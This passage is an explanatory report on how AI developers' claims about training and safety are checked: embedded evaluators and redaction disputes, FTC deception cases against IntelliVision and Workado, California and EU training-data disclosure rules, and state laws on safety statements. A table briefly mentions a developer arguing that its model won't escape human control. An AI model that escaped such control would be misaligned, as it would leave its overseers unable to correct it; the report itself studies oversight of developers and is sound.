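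In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. They said the companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026) adds that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

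The companies' replies partly confirm the story. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove confidential details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts. METR's agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol is separate evidence that OpenAI had held a right of approval a few months earlier. The central claim is therefore well supported, but the exact dates depend on anonymous sources.

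The companies' fears have some basis. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, with code names for the most sensitive projects. But METR reported in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. One of Reuters' sources explained that a company's most valuable secrets can also be the facts someone needs to judge a model's risk.

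Later agreements have given evaluators more freedom, but companies still control much of the evidence. In mid-October, Anthropic gave six METR employees offices, equipment and access to internal tools, but could still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that METR published its assessment of Anthropic's rate of progress three weeks later, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers could see METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but not much of the reasoning behind it.

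OpenAI announced its own pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Apollo secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, which should make it harder for anyone to overstate what it checked. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors, but argues that the pilot falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The published terms support this criticism, since Apollo has "scoped rules of access" and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of one area, the company's internal alignment tests.

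Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay is sensible if the report would help attackers. A delay is much harder to justify when the problem is a false statement about training data, because users keep relying on the statement in the meantime.

Charnock and colleagues propose a fair rule for redactions. A company could remove sensitive information but not findings that merely look bad, and the evaluator would state whether the cuts affect the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues would send disagreements to arbitration. Many audits of training claims would hardly need these rules, because the auditor could report the result while revealing almost nothing that a competitor could use. For example, she could write, "We searched the final file list for this archive, using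 a method that found 98 of 100 copies we had planted, and found nothing."

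## What the law makes developers disclose and forbids them to misstate

Auditors see only what a company agrees to show them, but a government agency can demand the records and sue over a false claim. Some laws forbid companies to mislead customers about anything they choose to advertise, including training. Others require developers to publish certain facts about training.

### The US test for a deceptive claim

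The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main US law against misleading commercial claims, Section 5 of the FTC Act. In a policy statement, the FTC (1983) explained that it considers a claim deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. It includes a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead.
2. It would mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

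The FTC doesn't have to show that a claim misled anyone. It judges an advertisement by its overall impression, so accurate fine print may not make up for a false headline. If reasonable customers could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. A claim like Adobe's about Firefly could therefore be risky if customers reasonably took "licensed" to mean that people had made the pictures.

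Sellers are not responsible for every misunderstanding. The FTC's example is a customer who believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The agency also generally ignores obvious exaggeration that ordinary customers don't take seriously. A claim like "extensively red-teamed" may not fall into this category, even though it is vague. The FTC rejected the exaggeration defence for a television antenna advertised as an "electronic miracle", because the rest of the advertisement encouraged people to believe it.

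The FTC (1984) also requires companies to have a "reasonable basis" for any factual claim before they publish it. A company that guesses correctly has still broken the law, although the FTC often does not sue if later evidence shows that the claim was true. The amount of evidence required depends on factors such as the harm a false claim could do, the cost of checking, and what experts consider reasonable. A company that says "tests prove" must have the tests. A developer that advertised "our filter removed all personal data" without measuring what the filter missed would therefore violate this requirement, even if no personal data remained.

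### Two cases about training data

IntelliVision sold facial recognition software for home security systems and advertised "zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces". According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, it had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and created several variants of each. If it made ten variants per person, it could truthfully have claimed a million images, but they would still have shown only about 100,000 faces. The difference matters because altered pictures of one person teach a model little about how other people look.

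The FTC listed the training claim among the statements it considered false or misleading. It also alleged that IntelliVision had no tests to support its claim of zero bias. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had tested the company's algorithms and found different error rates for people of different sexes and regions of birth. By one measure, the algorithms were not among the 100 best the institute had tested.

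IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) reports that the FTC made its order final in January 2025. The order forbids the company to misrepresent its facial recognition software's accuracy, performance across demographic groups, or ability to detect a photograph held up to the camera. It also requires competent testing before the company makes such claims again. The order doesn't mention claims about training data. A new false claim that the software was trained on "millions of faces" might still violate it, but the FTC would have to argue that customers took the number as a claim about accuracy.

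Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, mostly to people who write marketing copy. It advertised 98% accuracy and said the tool was "trained on blog posts, Wikipedia, essays, and more". But according to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway had built the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado had neither trained the model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted.

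The students had tested their model on non-academic writing and published the results. Its best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. The FTC compares this to a coin toss, which is a little unfair because, if both figures come from an equal mix of human and AI text, the model correctly classified about 96% of the human texts. But Workado's tool was of very little use to a customer who wanted to know whether a detector would flag her AI-written advertisement.

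The FTC charged Workado only over its accuracy claim. In its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), it used the training data to explain why that claim could not be true. Most training claims will probably matter in such cases in the same way, because it is easier to show that customers cared about accuracy than that they cared whether the model was trained on Wikipedia.

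The FTC's final order, from August 2025, forbids Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work without good evidence. Workado must keep that evidence. This includes records of how it avoided overlap between training and test data, and of why the test data suits the product's expected use. Workado must also email its subscribers about the settlement. The required email covers the accuracy claim but not the false statement about blogs and Wikipedia, so customers who believed that statement may still believe it.

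Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector to independent testing. The FTC declined because it thought the duty to have evidence was enough. Its earlier summary of the settlement said Workado would have to publish the evidence for each claim on its website, but the final order doesn't require this. The public therefore has to rely on the FTC to check Workado's evidence.

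Neither order required the company to pay anything. The FTC can seek a fine if a company later violates a final order, and it put the maximum at $51,744 per violation when it announced the IntelliVision settlement. A developer that makes a false training claim for the first time may therefore risk little more than an order to stop, although state authorities and customers may have other grounds to sue.

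### The 2026 inquiries

In October 2026, the FTC demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each demand was more than 50 pages long, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials, and documents about privacy policies. Customers usually find claims about training in a company's marketing and privacy policies. Later that month, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

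Neither article mentions a suspected false statement about training data, but the demands show how the FTC could investigate one. Unlike an outside tester, the FTC can require a company to hand over both an advertisement and the internal evidence for it, so it can find out whether anyone checked the claim before publishing it. A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October for allegedly misleading users, including children, about how safe its chatbot was. That lawsuit concerns an outcome claim, although the attorneys general may look for evidence about training to support their case.

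### What California makes developers publish

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. It took effect in January 2026 and applies to systems released since 2022. The summary must address 12 points, such as the sources of the data, whether the developer bought or licensed any of it, whether it contains personal information, and how the developer cleaned it. The law covers fine-tuning data as well as pretraining data.

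Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) goes through all 12 points in about a page and a half. Anthropic's filing is longer. The table compares some of their answers, with Anthropic's as quoted or described by Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*

| What the law requires | Inflection AI's answer | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The number of data points, which may be a range | 4 to 5 petabytes, with thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per dataset | "Billions of tokens" of text, images and multimedia |
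| Whether copyright, trademarks or patents protect any of the data | Some of it may be protected | It may include such material |
| Whether it includes aggregate consumer information (facts about groups of customers) | Not to its knowledge, but it may do so incidentally | It may, if web pages or acquired datasets contain any |
| When the developer collected the data | Since 2022, and continuing | The system cards give dates for public data, and other collection is continuing |
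| When the developer first used the data | 2022 | No date |

Readers can't learn much from these numbers. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so four petabytes would hold about 1,000 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3, a well-documented model from 2024, on 15 trillion. Inflection presumably counted raw data that it later filtered, or a lot of audio, but it doesn't explain this in the filing. Anthropic's "billions" is accurate in that 15 trillion is 15,000 billion, but a reader would imagine a collection thousands of times too small. Johnston also could not find the collection dates in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

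The answers about consumer information are even less useful. Anthropic's is circular, saying in effect that the data includes such information if it includes it. Inflection says that it knows of none but that there may be some. Inflection is at least honest about what it knows, but neither company says whether it looked.

Johnston noticed that Anthropic's filing read as if its own chatbot had written it. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classified all of it as AI-generated, and the PDF's title still began with "DRAFT". Pangram's makers say that it wrongly flags one human text in 10,000, and Johnston concludes that there is a 99.99% chance that AI wrote the filing. That chance also depends on how often companies have AI write such documents, which his figure leaves out. But AI very probably did write the filing, because even if only 1% of such documents were AI-written and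 Pangram detected just half of those, about 98% of the filings it flagged would be AI-written.

Having a model draft a legal document is fine if someone checks the draft against the company's records. Johnston's better evidence that this check may not have happened is an experiment in which he asked Claude to write a deliberately vague filing for an imaginary AI company. Some of the phrases it wrote were nearly identical to phrases in Anthropic's filing. If someone who had never seen Anthropic's data could have written much of Anthropic's filing, readers can't learn much about the data from it.

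Johnston also points out that the filing mentions web crawling and commercial suppliers, but not the printed books that Anthropic bought and scanned or the pirated ones it downloaded. The law covers only data used to develop a system, so the omission is a violation only if Anthropic used these books to develop one. Johnston assumes that it did. He acknowledges that Anthropic's filing may be the best among its peers, and *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* found it more detailed than OpenAI's or Google's. Google used one short statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to Gemini.

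Legislators are partly to blame for the vagueness. The first draft of the bill required "a description" of the data. After companies objected that this would expose trade secrets, legislators changed it to "a high-level summary" and allowed ranges instead of exact numbers. Johnston adds that developers don't have to reveal whether the data contained abuse images, benchmark questions or information about biological weapons, or how they filtered these out. AB 2013 therefore does little to help anyone check the data exclusions that safety researchers care about most. It also doesn't cover red teaming, and it covers refusal training only by requiring developers to mention the datasets they used for it.

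xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued in federal court at the end of 2025 to block the law. It argued that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation, in breach of the Fifth Amendment, and forces it to speak, in breach of the First. It also argued that competitors would learn more from the disclosures than consumers would. The lawsuit was still going on when Johnston wrote about it in 2026, but xAI had by then published a disclosure that he found as vague as the others. If companies can comply without revealing anything specific, it is hard to see how the law exposes their secrets.

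### The EU's summary of training content

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission has provided a form for this, so readers can compare companies more easily than in California. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025. Providers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply.

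The form covers public datasets, data from third parties, web crawling, users' data and synthetic data. For web crawling, providers have to list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they took, though smaller companies can list fewer. A large newspaper can therefore check whether its website is listed, which it can't do with any Californian filing. If the site is there, the provider has admitted using it. But like most other evidence about training data, the list is better for proving inclusion than exclusion, because a missing site may be among the other 90% of scraped domains, or its articles may have come from somewhere else, such as a purchased dataset.

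Providers must also name the models that generated their synthetic data if those models are on the market. Users can then at least ask whether the new model may have picked up behaviors from those models. But the form covers training content, so it includes very little about how the developer rewarded the model during training and nothing about how hard the developer tried to make it fail in testing. The form also describes data in categories, so a novelist still can't use it to find out whether the developer used her book.

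### Why disclosure may not help

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, published by ten Stanford researchers in January 2026, explains why laws like these may achieve less than their supporters hope. Advocates often compare training summaries to nutrition labels. The researchers accept the comparison but note that these labels have worked rather badly in the United States.

The specification gap is the difference between what a law is supposed to achieve and what it makes companies disclose. One goal of AB 2013 is to protect personal information. The law requires developers to disclose whether their training data contains any, which is enough for someone who wants to avoid products trained on personal data. But someone who wants to know whether a company used her own medical blog needs to submit the text and get a yes or no, and no current law gives her that right. Authors have the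 same problem, because "some of our data may be protected by copyright" is true of nearly every large model and doesn't help anyone find out whether a particular book was used.

The enforcement gap is the difference between what companies must disclose and what anyone verifies. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the food products it sampled misstated how much vitamin A and C they contained. Regulators then stopped checking labels by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the agency obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Vitamins are easy to measure in a laboratory, but nobody can measure the contents of a training set by testing the finished model, and few government agencies employ people who could inspect the data itself.

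AB 2013 also doesn't specify who enforces it. The state's attorney general can probably sue under California's general law against unfair competition, which carries a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue only if the missing disclosure cost them money, and they can't collect penalties. In the EU, the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026, by up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher. A company with worldwide annual sales of $20 billion could face an EU fine of up to $600 million, and California would need to prove at least 240,000 violations to reach that amount.

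Weak penalties can make it sensible for a company to stay silent. A developer that admits to using a collection of pirated books could face an expensive copyright lawsuit. If it leaves them out of its summary and someone notices, it risks a much smaller penalty.

The impact gap is the difference between publishing information and changing what anyone does. Few users will read a long list of datasets, and those who do may have no better product to switch to, because nearly every developer trains on as much of the web as it can. Companies can also adapt in unhelpful ways. After a US law required food companies to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because declaring too much was less risky than declaring too little. Statements that training data "may include" personal information or copyrighted works similarly protect the company whatever the data contains, but don't help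 a reader choose between two products.

Disclosures can be useful even if not every customer reads them. Journalists, researchers, competitors and lawyers can read them and explain what they mean, and the Stanford researchers themselves recommend designing disclosures for such people. In the Workado case, for example, the Norwegian students had published what they trained their model on and how it performed, so anyone who compared this with Workado's website could see that the company's claims were wrong. A company that has to publish a specific statement also gives regulators something they can prove false. Competitors can sometimes sue too, as the juice company POM Wonderful did over how Coca-Cola presented a pomegranate drink.

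A disclosure law can also make companies investigate their own data. Johnston thinks this may have been one purpose of AB 2013. A developer can't give a specific answer about personal information until somebody has looked for it, and the search may turn up a problem the company wants to fix.

These replies are persuasive for detailed disclosures but much less so for the Californian filings so far. "Billions of tokens" is too vague to expose a lie, and a company can write that a dataset may include consumer information without searching it. The researchers want legislators to choose a clear goal, require a standard form and have a properly funded agency enforce the rules. They mention that Mexico shows signs of enforcing its food labelling rules more strictly, so the poor American record may come from how the United States enforced its labels rather than from labelling itself. The EU has a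 standard form and penalties, but individuals still have no way to search the data.

### Laws on safety statements

Three US states also regulate what the largest developers say about severe risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models (defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations) from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from these models or about how they manage it. The law mainly addresses incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and must not misstate how they implement it or whether they comply with it. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

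Whether SB 53 applies to a training claim therefore depends on the kind of harm involved:

| Claim | Does the ban on false statements cover it? |
|---|---|
| "We filtered instructions for biological weapons out of the pretraining data." | Yes, because it is about managing a catastrophic risk |
| "Outside testers attacked the model for four weeks and got no help with biological weapons." | Yes, for the same reason |
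| "No reward depended on the model's reasoning." | Probably, if the developer uses it to argue that the model won't escape human control |
| "We left your novel out of the training data." | No |
| "We do not train on your conversations." | No |

The FTC or a state attorney general could still challenge the last two claims under consumer law. The threshold for computing power is another limit, because a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations is outside the definition, however capable it is.

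SB 53 is also more lenient than the FTC's test, because it exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic's original rating of its biological-weapons risk, which overlooked the contractor chats, would be exempt only if it was reasonable as well as made in good faith. This treats honest mistakes fairly, as long as companies that failed to check can't excuse themselves by saying they didn't know.

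Large developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outsiders took part. This makes it harder for a developer to avoid disclosing that it had no outside testing, but it can still comply without saying how much the testing covered.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The state's attorney general can also sue them for false statements. Like SB 53, the law helps check claims about severe risks but doesn't help with ordinary questions about privacy or copyright. Incident reports can still expose a false training claim indirectly.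 If a model helps with an attack that its developer said it was trained to refuse, investigators will want to know what the training involved.

None of these rules makes an outsider check a developer's statements before users rely on them. Illinois comes closest with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Until then, a false statement in Illinois may go unnoticed until an incident, a leak or an investigation, as in California and New York.

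An annual audit could catch some of the mistakes that developers have so far had to find themselves, such as a safety classifier that isn't running. How much it helps check claims about training will depend on what the auditor is required to examine. If she checks only whether a developer follows its safety framework, she will look at training records only where the framework depends on them. She might confirm that the company filtered out weapons research but never open the part of the file list that would show whether it trained on a customer's emails.
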